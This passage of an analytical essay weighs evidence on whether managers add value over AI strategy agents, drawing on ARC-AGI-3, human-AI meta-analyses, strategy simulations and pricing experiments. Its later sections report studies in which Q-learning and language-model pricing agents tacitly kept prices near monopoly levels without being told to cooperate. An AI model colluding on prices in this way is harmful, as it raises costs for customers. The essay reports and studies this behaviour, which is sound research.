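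That score comes from the standard harness, the software that connects every model to the games in the same way and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features, Astra scored 99.9%. The lower score is better for comparing models from different companies, but the higher one is closer to what a firm could get from Astra, because a firm can use the developer's tools. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model got past the first level with the standard harness, but Sol solved all six levels once the software retained its reasoning.

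Memory features of this kind are general, but people can also build a harness for one particular game. Much of the agent's ability in that game then comes from the people who built the harness. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

Neshenko and Ryall note that a child can recognise a new handwritten character after seeing it once, while AI typically needs vastly more data. ARC Prize measured something similar by counting the actions taken to complete each level of its test. It tested about 500 members of the public and used the median among those who completed each level as the human baseline. Astra, with OpenAI's memory features, needed fewer actions than that baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected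 people to remain better than AI at this.

Before its first game, Astra had also learned from far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. A game gives immediate feedback on every move, whereas a new business model may produce one useful result a year.

The evidence on continual learning goes back to 1989, when researchers described how a neural network loses an old skill as it learns a new one, because the new training overwrites the old settings. ARC Prize also uses "continual learning" to mean carrying lessons from one level of a game to the next. In May, Opus 4.7 solved the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It kept a version of this belief on the second level, which needed a different action, and never recovered. Astra kept precise notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans, in a shorthand it invented while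 playing. Notes like these let a firm work around the forgetting that happens in training, though they don't cure it. Forgetting can't be holding back the agents in the lock-in model, because Neshenko and Ryall give them a memory of every choice and result.

Neshenko and Ryall's argument about causal reasoning relies partly on a result from Judea Pearl's work that observation alone cannot reveal some causal effects. Suppose the chain's shops with wide aisles sell more, but the chain built wide aisles mainly in rich towns. More sales records of the same kind may never separate the effect of the aisles from the effect of the towns' wealth, but widening the aisles in 20 randomly chosen shops would. This limit applies equally to human analysts and machines. An agent that chooses the firm's business model also isn't confined to observation, since it changes what the firm does and records the result.

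Their other evidence is a 2024 review, which concluded that many tests of causal reasoning give AI credit for repeating causal facts from its training data. ARC-AGI-3 makes it harder to succeed that way because its games are new. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified within six steps that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out how to combine them to reproduce the target picture. ARC Prize says the test requires "causal world models" and concludes that Astra "clears this bar". But the same action in these games always has the same effect, unlike a price cut. Csaszar and colleagues still listed causal reasoning among AI's significant limitations in their 2026 introduction, and the games are too simple to show whether that remains true for markets.

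The evidence on goals is a 2022 paper in which the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that current AI designs only predict text or pursue rewards that somebody else specified. Astra worked out each game's goal with very little feedback. This falls short of what LeCun meant, because the designers had put a goal there to find and the model's task was always to win. It may still be enough for strategy. A search for new business models needs intermediate goals, such as finding out why customers borrow carpet cleaners, but the owners can supply the final goal of maximising cash flow.

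The ARC Prize results therefore remove most of the support for the claim about novel problems and weaken the claims about few examples, causes and goals. They don't directly test awareness of unawareness. Every game has a fixed set of controls and a solution that people have found, so players never have to consider whether they need a control the game doesn't provide. ARC Prize describes the games as closed-ended, does not claim that Astra matches human intelligence in general, and is still considering how to test open-ended innovation.

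### From a gap in AI to a strength in people

Even if AI has a real gap, that does not show that a particular manager can fill it. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, but this means that at least two people solved each one. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the best results in a group can easily be much higher than the average person's. If ten people try a puzzle and each has a 30% chance of solving it, at least two will succeed about 85% of the time, while a firm that relies on one of them has only a 30% chance.

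Neshenko and Ryall have a good reply as far as their theorems go. The theorems require only that one manager in the whole market sometimes finds something her agents miss, however small her chance of success. They also say that whether any particular person uses this ability is a separate question. But how much people contribute depends on how often managers succeed, and the paper has no evidence about that.

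A more awkward problem is that nothing looks wrong in a settled market. Neshenko and Ryall write that people treat observations that "do not fit" as anomalies and look for new explanations. They recommend that firms review their agents' catalogues when forecast errors persist. In the equilibrium they describe, however, forecasts match results almost perfectly. A manager who reads her agent's reports will therefore find no anomaly when the firm is most firmly locked in, even though it may have been neglecting a better plan for years.

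The manager could still notice things that the reports leave out, such as the customers who wanted to borrow a carpet cleaner. This is the best answer to the problem, but it relies on her having information the agent lacks. If the shops recorded conversations at the till and gave the agent the transcripts, it might find the same clue. She could also search without such a clue, because she knows that a comfortable firm may be missing something, but an agent could follow the same rule.

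### Managers fall into the same traps

People who run firms without AI also stop learning about alternatives. Suppose the chain's shops miss their weekly sales targets because their stockrooms are badly organised. A manager thinks the staff are lazy and demands more effort. The staff serve customers instead of tidying, and sales rise for a week, so she concludes that effort was the problem. The stockrooms get worse, so she has to push harder the next month, and she never spends a week reorganising them.

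Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, who studied managers' neglect of process improvement, call this a capability trap. The stockroom manager is right that pressure raises sales this week, but that success keeps her from discovering that she is wrong about the option she hasn't tried. If knowing that they might be missing something reliably freed people from capability traps, such traps would be rare and short-lived.

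One reply is that not everyone in an organisation shares the manager's belief. A new employee who has worked in a well-run stockroom can see the problem on her first day, whereas copies of one agent would all have the same catalogue. This is an advantage for people, provided somebody listens to the new employee. But a firm could also build agents with different data and catalogues and compare their proposals.

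The person who sees what an agent missed may work outside the firm that uses it. Neshenko and Ryall expect that new firms may have to supply an even larger share of new business models once established firms delegate strategy to AI. An entrepreneur who opens a rental shop across the road shows that people can find what the chain's agent missed, but her success contributes nothing to the chain and may take away some of its customers.

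### An agent that edits its own catalogue

An agent could also propose changes to its catalogue. Suppose the chain lets its agent read trade magazines every night. The agent reads about a town where residents rent tools from a shared store, and it adds a permanent rental plan to its catalogue. This is frame expansion, even though no manager chose the new element.

New combinations of elements the agent already has would still be within-frame innovation. A dispute about whether AI can expand its frame is therefore partly about where new elements come from, and software can collect them.

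Neshenko and Ryall make the stronger claim that current AI systems "cannot detect that the frame itself is inadequate". They argue that when a language model lists what it might not know, such as a chef's secret recipe or an unpublished experiment, it is repeating phrases from its training text, and that the list doesn't redirect what the system does next.

That is a sensible test, and Astra seems to have met it in one experiment. ARC Prize gave the model a separate workspace where it could write and run programs. In a maze game, Astra first wrote a program for finding its way. It then added new kinds of things to its model of the game (combat and moving patrols) and used another program to check its predictions against what happened. But wrong predictions soon show up in a game, and a locked-in firm may get no such warning.

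Firms could still require a person to approve every permanent change to a catalogue. This would preserve people's authority, but approving an agent's proposal is different from thinking of it.

A better reply is that somebody has to choose the agent's sources. An agent that reads only retail magazines will not find an idea that appears only in a hospital's purchasing records, and one that reads everything will add thousands of useless plans. That choice requires some sense of what might be missing. People may well be better at this today, but they can choose the sources once and then leave the agent alone, so their role may be in designing the system rather than running it.

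### Reasons to grant the assumption anyway

The assumption is useful even if it overstates what people can see, because it separates ability from incentive. A manager who leaves a mediocre plan in place may have had no better idea, or she may have had reasons not to look for one. Neshenko and Ryall grant her the ability to find new plans, which lets them study her incentives alone. They reach the pessimistic result that a manager may rationally leave a profitable agent undisturbed. The assumption makes this result more convincing, because a manager who knew she was less likely to find anything would usually have even less reason to search.

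Neshenko and Ryall's optimistic conclusion, that humans have a vital role in deciding when to change the frame, has less support. Their model assumes that people can find new plans, so it can't be evidence of this. It also assumes that agents never add options themselves, a restriction that is easy to overlook because Neshenko and Ryall are generous to AI in most other respects.

The restriction greatly affects how much people contribute. Suppose a new business model would be worth $1 million. A manager's search costs $50,000 and has a 20% chance of finding one. If the agent can't search, she contributes 0.2 × $1 million − $50,000 = $150,000 on average.

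Suppose the agent can also search, at almost no cost, and succeeds 15% of the time. If its chance of success is independent of hers, at least one of them finds a new model 32% of the time. She raises the chance by 17 percentage points and still contributes $120,000. But if she and the agent look in the same places, so that she succeeds whenever it does, she raises the chance by only 5 points. That increase is worth $50,000, which is what her search costs, so she contributes nothing. She can therefore add value without an ability that AI lacks, as long as she looks where the agent doesn't.

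## Evidence on whether people improve on AI acting alone

Researchers can measure whether people catch what their agents miss, and overrides are the easiest place to start. Suppose the household-goods agent makes 1,000 decisions about whether to stock a product and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer changes 60 of the decisions. She fixes 25 errors but reverses 35 decisions that were right, so the chain ends up with 110 wrong decisions, 10 more than it would have had without her.

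### When an override pays

Counting errors is enough only if every error costs the same. Let k be the number of overrides, p the share of them that fix an error, G the average gain from a fix, L the average loss from a spoiled decision, and C the cost of the whole review. Then:

Human contribution = k × (p × G − (1 − p) × L) − C

This is positive when:

p > (L + C ÷ k) ÷ (G + L)

If gains and losses are equal and the review is free, more than half of the overrides must be right for the review to add value. The reviewer is right on 25 of 60, or 42%. But suppose the agent is too cautious, and all 60 overrides add products that it turned down. A product that sells well earns $10,000, and one that doesn't loses $4,000. The share that must be right then falls to 4,000 ÷ 14,000, or 29%, and her overrides earn a net 25 × $10,000 − 35 × $4,000 = $110,000.

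She has to read all 1,000 decisions to find the 60 she wants to change. If reading each decision costs $50, the review costs $50,000 and her net contribution is $60,000. At $150 each, the review costs $150,000 and the chain loses $40,000, even though her overrides make money before that cost is counted.

In practice, the hard part is finding p. The chain gets sales figures for products the reviewer adds but not for those she removes, so it never learns whether the agent was right about the removed ones. To find out, the chain could ignore a random half of her overrides and compare the results. It could do this cheaply with products, but not with a one-time move upmarket.

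### Whether a person knows something the algorithm doesn't

Even a reviewer whose overrides lose money may know something useful. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, describe a statistical test for this. It asks whether a person's judgement still predicts the outcome once the algorithm's inputs are accounted for. If the person knows nothing extra, then:

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

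Y is the outcome, Ŷ is the person's prediction and X is everything the algorithm can see. The formula means that among cases with the same X, the prediction and the outcome are statistically independent.

Suppose two lamps look identical in the agent's data, with the same price, supplier and season. The manager expects one to sell well and the other to fail, and exactly one does sell well. If she has no extra knowledge, she will pick the right lamp half the time. The test takes many such pairs and, about a thousand times, swaps her two predictions in a random selection of them and recalculates her error. If her real predictions are more accurate than nearly all the shuffled sets, she knows something that the agent's data doesn't contain.

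Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The algorithm was a simple risk score based on nine items, such as pulse and blood pressure. They treated a doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment, die within 30 days, or come back within 30 days of going home.

The doctors made the right decision for 55% of patients, whereas a rule of admitting everyone with a score above 1 was right for 60%. The rule caught 98% of the patients who needed care, compared with 99% for the doctors.

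But the doctors passed the test easily. In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, there were 44 in which the doctors admitted only one patient and only one patient had a bad outcome. In 42 of those 44, the doctors had correctly admitted the patient who went on to have the bad outcome. Coin tosses would produce a result this lopsided less than once in a billion attempts.

Doctors can ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. No formula that uses only the nine items can capture this, but one with a tenth item might, so the test detects knowledge that people have now and a machine could acquire later. The test doesn't measure how useful that knowledge is. Alur and colleagues call passing the test a necessary condition for people and algorithms to do better together, but somebody must still find a good way to combine them. Their study had no group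 of doctors overriding the score.

Other departures from a formula are only noise. Alur and colleagues cite research finding that Louisiana judges gave young offenders longer sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost.

A firm could run this test on thousands of products, but it could hardly do so on changes of business model, because the test needs many pairs of situations that look the same to the agent. Alur and colleagues also warn that their method works poorly when an algorithm has many inputs.

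### Averages over hundreds of experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to find out whether people and AI usually do better together. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expresses each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means a gap of 2.3 points.

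Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The formula for human contribution instead always compares the combination with the AI alone. The two baselines are the same in experiments where the AI alone did better than the people, and there the combination did even worse (g = −0.54). This figure is more relevant here because a firm has most reason to delegate the tasks at which AI is better. Where people did better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46).

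Two tasks from one experiment show the contrast. The participants, the interface and the AI's accuracy were the same in both:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People spoiled 40 more of the AI's answers than they fixed for every 1,000 hotel reviews, but fixed 170 more than they spoiled for every 1,000 birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. A person's solo score isn't part of the formula for human contribution, but it seems to help predict how often she will fix and spoil the AI's choices.

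The type of task mattered too. When the task was to choose from a set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When it was to create something, such as a text or an image, they did somewhat better (g = 0.19). The creation figure rests on only 34 results and is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant. Strategy involves both drafting plans and choosing among them.

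A reanalysis of the same 74 papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, attributes the poor results partly to how researchers designed the experiments. Most never told participants how their decisions had turned out, so people couldn't learn when to trust the AI. There is tentative evidence that the experiments that gave this feedback had better results. Explanations from the AI were associated with better results when people also got feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. This is a fair defence of people who review thousands of similar decisions, but a weaker one for people who work on strategy, where feedback may take years.

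### The same question for generative AI

Most of the AI in those experiments was an older kind that sorts or predicts. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text or images, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability.

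| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the last comparison | 370 | 171 |

The two analyses cover almost entirely different experiments and reach the same conclusion. The loss is larger in the newer one, but the margins of error overlap, and leaving out unusual experiments reduces the loss in the newer one to −0.20. The difference therefore doesn't show that people have become a greater hindrance. There is also no sign that generative AI has made people and AI work better together.

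Only 171 of the 1,955 results, or 9%, include a measurement of the AI alone. The other 91% show only what AI adds to a person's work. Vaccaro and her co-authors also warn that experiments with an AI-alone group may differ in other ways from those without one.

The 2026 analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review is slow, so many of the experiments probably used models much weaker than those available by late 2026. It doesn't report separate results for stronger models. In the earlier analysis, people did the most harm where the AI was already better than they were. This suggests that as AI improves, people will do harm on more tasks if they keep reviewing its work in the same way.

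### Dividing the work instead of reviewing it

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its answer and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their results were better than average (g = 0.22), but three experiments are too few to be conclusive. In *AutoAnalysis*, people and AI together also did better when they divided the work. The paper treats this as a hypothesis for future experiments, because tasks that are easy to divide may also differ in other ways.

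The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports that John Horton and Peyman Shahidi found that when people and AI agents divide work, it is most efficient to group the agent's tasks together, with human input at the start and the end.

A calculation shows why this might be so, and when it might not. Suppose an agent draws up a ten-step plan. It costs $200 each time a manager briefs the agent or checks its work. An error costs $500 to correct if she finds it at once and $5,000 if she finds it only at the end.

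| Chance of an error at each step | Manager at start and end | Manager checks every step |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1,300 | $2,300 |
| 20% | $4,900 | $3,200 |

These are average total costs, assuming she catches every error and introduces no new ones when correcting them. Constant checks cost more than the errors they prevent when the agent is reliable, but she should check an unreliable agent as it works because its early mistakes spoil so many plans. As agents improve, it therefore becomes more efficient for people to set the goal at the start and accept or reject the result at the end.

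An efficient arrangement can still produce a poor strategy, however. The MIT initiative also mentions research by Renee Gosline, who found that well-placed friction improves outcomes with little loss of efficiency.

### AI alone in charge of a battery company

Research on strategy itself has mostly tested either AI alone or people with an AI assistant. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, had 34 language models play Back Bay Battery, a business school teaching simulation. The player runs a battery company for eight years. Each year, the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a small research budget between an established battery, which brings in about 80% of revenue at first, and a new technology.

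Around the fourth year, cheap foreign competition reduces sales of the old battery, whatever the player does. The new technology can replace that revenue, but only after several years of steady investment. A player who invests too much too early runs out of money. The simulation fires anyone who misses the sales forecasts too badly or makes a loss three years in a row.

Many language models have been trained on text about this game. When Allen and McDonald asked six of them how to win it, four gave detailed advice that matched published teaching materials. The researchers therefore renamed the company, the products and the customers. None of the six models could give useful advice about the renamed game.

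Allen and McDonald scored each player on total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology, weighted equally. The early models did badly, but several from late 2024 and early 2025 beat the average of 249 MBA students. OpenAI's o3-mini did best. More advanced models did worse, and GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below the student average. They made high profits from the old battery and neglected the new technology. In one game, GPT-5 paused all research on it "due to long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements".

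Whether this was bad strategy depends partly on what the owners wanted. The instructions didn't specify what the models should maximise, and the scoring gives one year's revenue from the new technology as much weight as eight years of profit. Owners who needed cash might have been pleased with GPT-5. The students were taking a course on this kind of dilemma, and they played at home without supervision. Allen and McDonald offer the students' scores only as context.

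The study shows how well AI performs alone on a task that resembles strategy, at least for models up to late 2025. No student worked with a model, so the study can't show what a person would have added.

In the 2024 comparison of business plans that Csaszar cites as early evidence, evaluators preferred plans edited by GPT-3.5 to the human versions by 0.14 standard deviations, according to Allen and McDonald's summary. GPT-3.5's ratings of start-ups had a correlation of 0.52 with expert judges' ratings. These results come from a model that is now very old. They compare the AI's work with people's, so they also don't show whether an entrepreneur would have improved the AI's version by revising it.

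### Managers with an AI assistant

*Beyond Black Boxes* (2026) reports an experiment in which 976 managers developed and revised a theory of how a business would create value. Some worked unaided, some used the language model GPT-4o as an ordinary chatbot, and some used three of the ten specialised AI assistants in Aristotle, a system that leads users through the reasoning behind a strategy. The experiment did not include a group in which AI worked alone.

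Expert raters judged that managers with GPT-4o produced modestly better theories than unaided managers, but that managers with Aristotle did not, on average. Aristotle had been expected to do better than the ordinary chatbot, according to an AEA RCT Registry entry that appears to describe the same trial.

Results varied between users. Experienced managers did better with Aristotle and did not become overconfident. Highly educated managers, such as those with doctorates, became more confident without producing better theories. This combination is dangerous in someone who reviews an agent, because confident reviewers override the agent more often, whether or not they are right.

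*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim, 2026) reports another experiment, in which 348 participants worked under time pressure. Those who used a language model considered more factors but in less depth, and their predictions were no better. According to a summary from Technology and Innovation Management, they also felt overloaded with information and felt less that the decision was their own.

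Expert ratings can also make assisted work look better than it is. Allen and McDonald describe a 2023 field experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On a business case too hard for GPT-4, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct recommendation than those who didn't. Yet evaluators rated the GPT-4 users' written recommendations higher. The ratings in *Beyond Black Boxes* may likewise reflect polished writing as well as good strategy.

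None of these experiments compares an agent that has a manager with the same agent working alone.

### People, AI and an average of the two

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), makes that comparison for one part of strategy, predicting which ventures will succeed. The researchers took 30 technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and asked which would raise the most. They registered the predictions while the campaigns were still running, so no large language model (LLM) could have learned the results in training.

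The language models compared every pair of the 30 projects twice. Together, 346 managers covered the same pairs, making three comparisons each, and the researchers combined their answers into one ranking. Three current or recent MBA students with professional experience in fields such as investment banking and consulting each ranked all 30 projects.

A perfect ranking would have a correlation of 1 with the actual results, and random guessing would average 0. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74, the best of the three experts 0.45, the managers 0.19 and the worst expert 0.04. With only 30 projects, the gap between Gemini and the best expert is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard.

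The managers did surprisingly well at picking the top projects. Their top five raised 85% as much as the actual top five, level with many of the best models, while the best expert's top five raised only 50% as much. A firm that backs a few ventures cares mostly about finding the winners, and for that purpose a crowd of ordinary managers was nearly as good as the best AI.

To test whether people could improve on the AI, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde averaged Gemini's ranking with the best expert's. The combined ranking scored 0.67, worse than Gemini's alone.

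A standard formula helps to explain the loss. When two rankings have equal weight, the correlation of their average with the actual results is approximately:

(a + h) ÷ √(2 × (1 + r))

Here a is the AI's correlation with the results, h is the expert's, and r is the correlation between the two rankings. In the draft, the correlations between experts and the top models range from roughly 0.2 to 0.58. If r is 0.58, the formula gives 0.67, the same as the researchers found. If r were 0.2, it would give 0.77, so an expert who was no more accurate but ranked the projects less like Gemini would have improved the result. Combining the two rankings beats Gemini alone only when r is below about 0.29.

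Giving the expert less weight would have avoided the loss but produced no real gain. With r at 0.58, even the best weights leave the combined score at 0.74.

The experiment also removed the most likely source of a human contribution, which is information the AI lacks. Everyone worked from the same 500-word summaries, written by GPT-5, which left out the projects' names and the public's comments. A real investor could call the founders or try the product. The doctors in the study by Alur and colleagues, who could talk to their patients, did add something. The Kickstarter result shows only that these people were no better than the AI at judging identical information, so they might still have added something with information of their own.

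Averaging is also a crude way to combine two judgements. Nobody checked the AI's reasoning for mistakes, the way a reviewer would.

The researchers learned that Gemini was the best model only after the results came in. Claude models, which score highly on many other tests, came near the bottom of the AI ranking. In a second set of 26 projects, the models that had done best before were again among the strongest, but the order changed considerably. A firm that delegated such predictions would need someone to choose a model in advance, and a poor choice could do it more harm than a poor reviewer.

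### Choosing from a list and changing direction

Nearly all this research tests whether people improve a delegated choice among options someone else has set, so it doesn't show whether people add useful options. The Kickstarter forecasters ranked 30 projects and couldn't propose another. The models that ran the battery company could divide the research budget but couldn't start renting batteries out. About 85% of the results in the 2024 analysis came from tasks with a fixed set of answers.

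Csaszar and colleagues expect firms to delegate first where AI's performance is easiest to measure. Researchers have run their experiments on the same kind of work, because they need a right answer to score a decision. The discouraging averages therefore come from work where AI is likely to have its greatest advantage.

Allen and McDonald came closest to testing a change of direction. They ran their simulation again with an instruction to concentrate on the new battery technology, in effect the advice of a person who expected it to prevail. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had neglected the new technology, did slightly better. But o3-mini, which had balanced the two batteries well without the instruction, spent too much on the new one, made losses and lost its job much earlier.

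The same nudge helped one agent slightly and seriously harmed another, so a manager would need to know which fault her agent had before she intervened. The researchers wrote their instruction in advance, but a manager could watch the results first. The researchers could test whether this helps by having a manager observe an agent for four simulated years and then intervene once, and comparing the final scores with those of the same agent left alone.

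## Evidence on whether AI agents get stuck and can free themselves

GPT-5's neglect of the new battery looks like strategic lock-in, but Neshenko and Ryall's theorem is about idealised agents. A real agent may instead keep to one course because that course is the best available, or because the agent expects rivals to retaliate if it changes.

Researchers have studied this most closely in pricing, where an agent can make the same kind of choice thousands of times. Most price changes are tactical, so these experiments show how agents learn, not how well they choose a business model.

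### Algorithms that learned to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two algorithms compete in a simulated market. Each sold a slightly different product and chose one of 15 prices every period. The algorithms used Q-learning, a method that keeps a score for every price in every situation, the situation here being the two prices charged in the previous period. After each period, the algorithm updates only the score of the price it has just charged:

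New score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation)

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on future profit, normally 0.95.

Like the agents in the lock-in model, these algorithms learn directly only about the actions they take. But they also choose some prices at random. Every choice is random at first, and then the random share shrinks, halving about every 69,000 periods at a mid-range setting. The algorithms settled after 850,000 periods on average, when about two choices in 10,000 were still random.

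Calvano and colleagues measured the algorithms' profits on a scale where 0% is the profit from competition and 100% is the profit of a monopolist that owns both firms. The algorithms scored between 70% and 90%. If each firm would earn $100,000 under competition and $200,000 under a monopoly, those scores would mean profits of $170,000 to $190,000 per firm. Nobody had told the algorithms to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

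A firm in belief-driven lock-in could earn more by switching, so Calvano and colleagues calculated how much each algorithm lost by not switching while its rival's strategy stayed the same. The average loss was 0.2% in the setting they examined most closely and at most 1.2% in any setting. By contrast, each firm in the Cournot example of lock-in gives up about 11% of what it could earn.

Punishment kept these prices high. If one algorithm cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to their earlier prices. When the researchers removed the conditions that make punishment work, most of the extra profit disappeared. For example, with δ at 0.35, the algorithms gave much less weight to future losses, and their score fell from over 80% to 16%.

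An agent that doesn't cut its price may be acting sensibly or making a mistake, and its behaviour looks the same either way. Suppose a shop earns $10,000 a week and its manager orders a price cut. If the rival's algorithm punishes cuts, the shop might earn $15,000 in the first week and $4,000 in each of the next five, for a six-week total of $35,000 instead of $60,000. The agent was then right to keep the price where it was. But if the agent has never tried the lower price and no rival responds, the shop might earn $11,000 every week after the cut, and the agent was wrong not to make it.

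### Punishment or too little exploration

Other researchers attribute high prices to poor learning. Calvano and colleagues themselves discuss a 2008 experiment in which algorithms with no memory and no concern for the future restricted their output even more than algorithms that could punish each other. Algorithms without memory can't punish anyone, so the ones in this experiment had probably failed to find their best strategy.

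In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Abada and Lambin (2023) simulated algorithms that operate batteries in a market and found that apparent collusion could come from imperfect exploration. Xu and Zhao (2024) show that in a broad class of games, including price competition, only strict Nash equilibria are stochastically stable, which roughly means that they survive in the long run when agents occasionally make random mistakes. They conclude that algorithms charge high prices because they have learned too little, not because they have learned to punish rivals.

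The closest match to belief-driven lock-in comes from simulated trading by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, as summarised by Hadfield and Koh. When an algorithm trades aggressively and random events cause a loss, it lowers its estimate of that strategy and stops using it. Eventually all the algorithms trade cautiously, and none learns that the aggressive strategy was better than it looked. The household-goods agent could make the same mistake if it first tried its high-quality plan in a week when snow kept customers at home.

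If too little exploration causes high prices, more exploration should lower them. According to Hadfield and Koh, Abada and Lambin found that prices did fall when they forced their algorithms to explore. By contrast, Calvano and colleagues found that profits tended to be highest when the algorithms explored extensively and revised their scores slowly, although too much exploration or too slow a revision eventually reduced profits. The cause of high prices therefore seems to depend on the algorithm and the market. The trading study shows that algorithms can get into a state very like lock-in, but high prices alone are not evidence of it.

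### Language models bring beliefs with them

Language models reach high prices far sooner. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices in a market like that of Calvano and colleagues. Every period, the model received its costs, the previous 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written the period before. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or of the rival also being software.

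Each run lasted only 300 periods, yet prices ended above the competitive level under both sets of instructions that the researchers tried. In the first set, they repeated that profit was the goal, and profits came close to a monopolist's. In the second, they explained that a lower price usually sells more and encouraged risky trials to gather data, and prices were lower. Fish and colleagues report that their results also hold with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

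A model can't test every combination of prices in 300 periods, so beliefs it acquired in training probably guided much of its pricing. The models' written plans contain some evidence of this. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one.

Fish and colleagues tested whether such sentences affected prices by resetting the runs to an early period, replacing the model's notes with a warning about price wars and letting the market continue. Prices were substantially higher than without the warning, so concern about price wars contributed to the high prices. The researchers don't claim it was the only cause.

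This concern can reflect real punishment and also keep an agent stuck at its current price. The models did tend to answer a price cut with lower prices for several periods, so the concern was at least partly accurate. But an agent that never cuts its price can't find out how severe the response would be, so it can't correct an overestimate. Under the profit-focused instructions, some prices exceeded the monopoly level, where both firms would have earned more by charging less. Fear of retaliation does not fully explain those prices, because the rival would have gained from following the cut.

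*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that agents choosing how much of several products to make divided the market between them. This could also lead to lock-in, because an agent that leaves a product to its rival gets no new sales figures for it and may not notice when the product becomes worth making again.

### The same models with different software around them

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested language models in a harsher market, where products are identical and every customer buys from the cheapest seller. Most standard learning algorithms end up charging little more than cost in such a market.

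The prices that language models set depended on how the researchers deployed them. Agents that read the full price history and set one price every period could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Other agents read a summary of past results and, every 25 periods, assigned a probability to each possible price. These agents moved towards the competitive price.

Bichler and colleagues reproduced the second group's behaviour with a simple rule. The agent keeps most of its previous probabilities, favours prices that have recently earned money, avoids prices above its current range and tries only a few slightly higher ones. Such an agent mostly repeats its past behaviour, but it isn't necessarily missing a profitable move, because once both sellers charge little more than cost, neither can gain by raising its price alone.

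The experiments also show how much it helps to learn about options a firm has not used. Some of the standard algorithms could see the rival's price and calculate what every other price would have earned. Two such algorithms settled near the competitive price within 10,000 periods, while markets of algorithms that learned only from their own results typically took about 600,000. A firm can do this calculation for the price of detergent if it knows how its customers respond, but it has no comparable formula for a business model that nobody has tried.

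Language models sometimes got a stuck market moving again without human help. When the rival followed a simple undercutting rule, the language model soon began charging a high price, and the rival's price rose too. In other markets, an agent held its price high for a while and then lowered it briefly to collect sales. To do this, an agent has to give up a sale now to change what the rival does later. The agents in the Cournot example would never do this because they look only one period ahead.

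### A proof that agents approach Nash play

Kang (2026) proves in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* that agents of a certain kind eventually behave almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium along the path the game takes. This result is more reassuring than Neshenko and Ryall's theorem because, in such an equilibrium, a firm could not go on overlooking a profitable switch.

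Each of Kang's agents has several hypotheses about how its rivals behave. It draws one at random, according to how likely it seems, and chooses the best response to that hypothesis rather than the option with the best expected result across all of them. Kang argues that this is closer to how language models work, because their answers are partly random. As evidence accumulates, nearly all the hypotheses an agent draws have the same best response as the true one.

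The main theorem assumes that agents have more information than those in the lock-in model. Kang's agents see everything their rivals do and know the payoff from each combination of actions, so they can calculate what an untried option would earn. The proof also requires their hypotheses to allow for the rivals' actual behavior, and excludes a class of games in which learning and choosing well are incompatible. Even under these conditions, the agents may remain wrong about situations that never arise.

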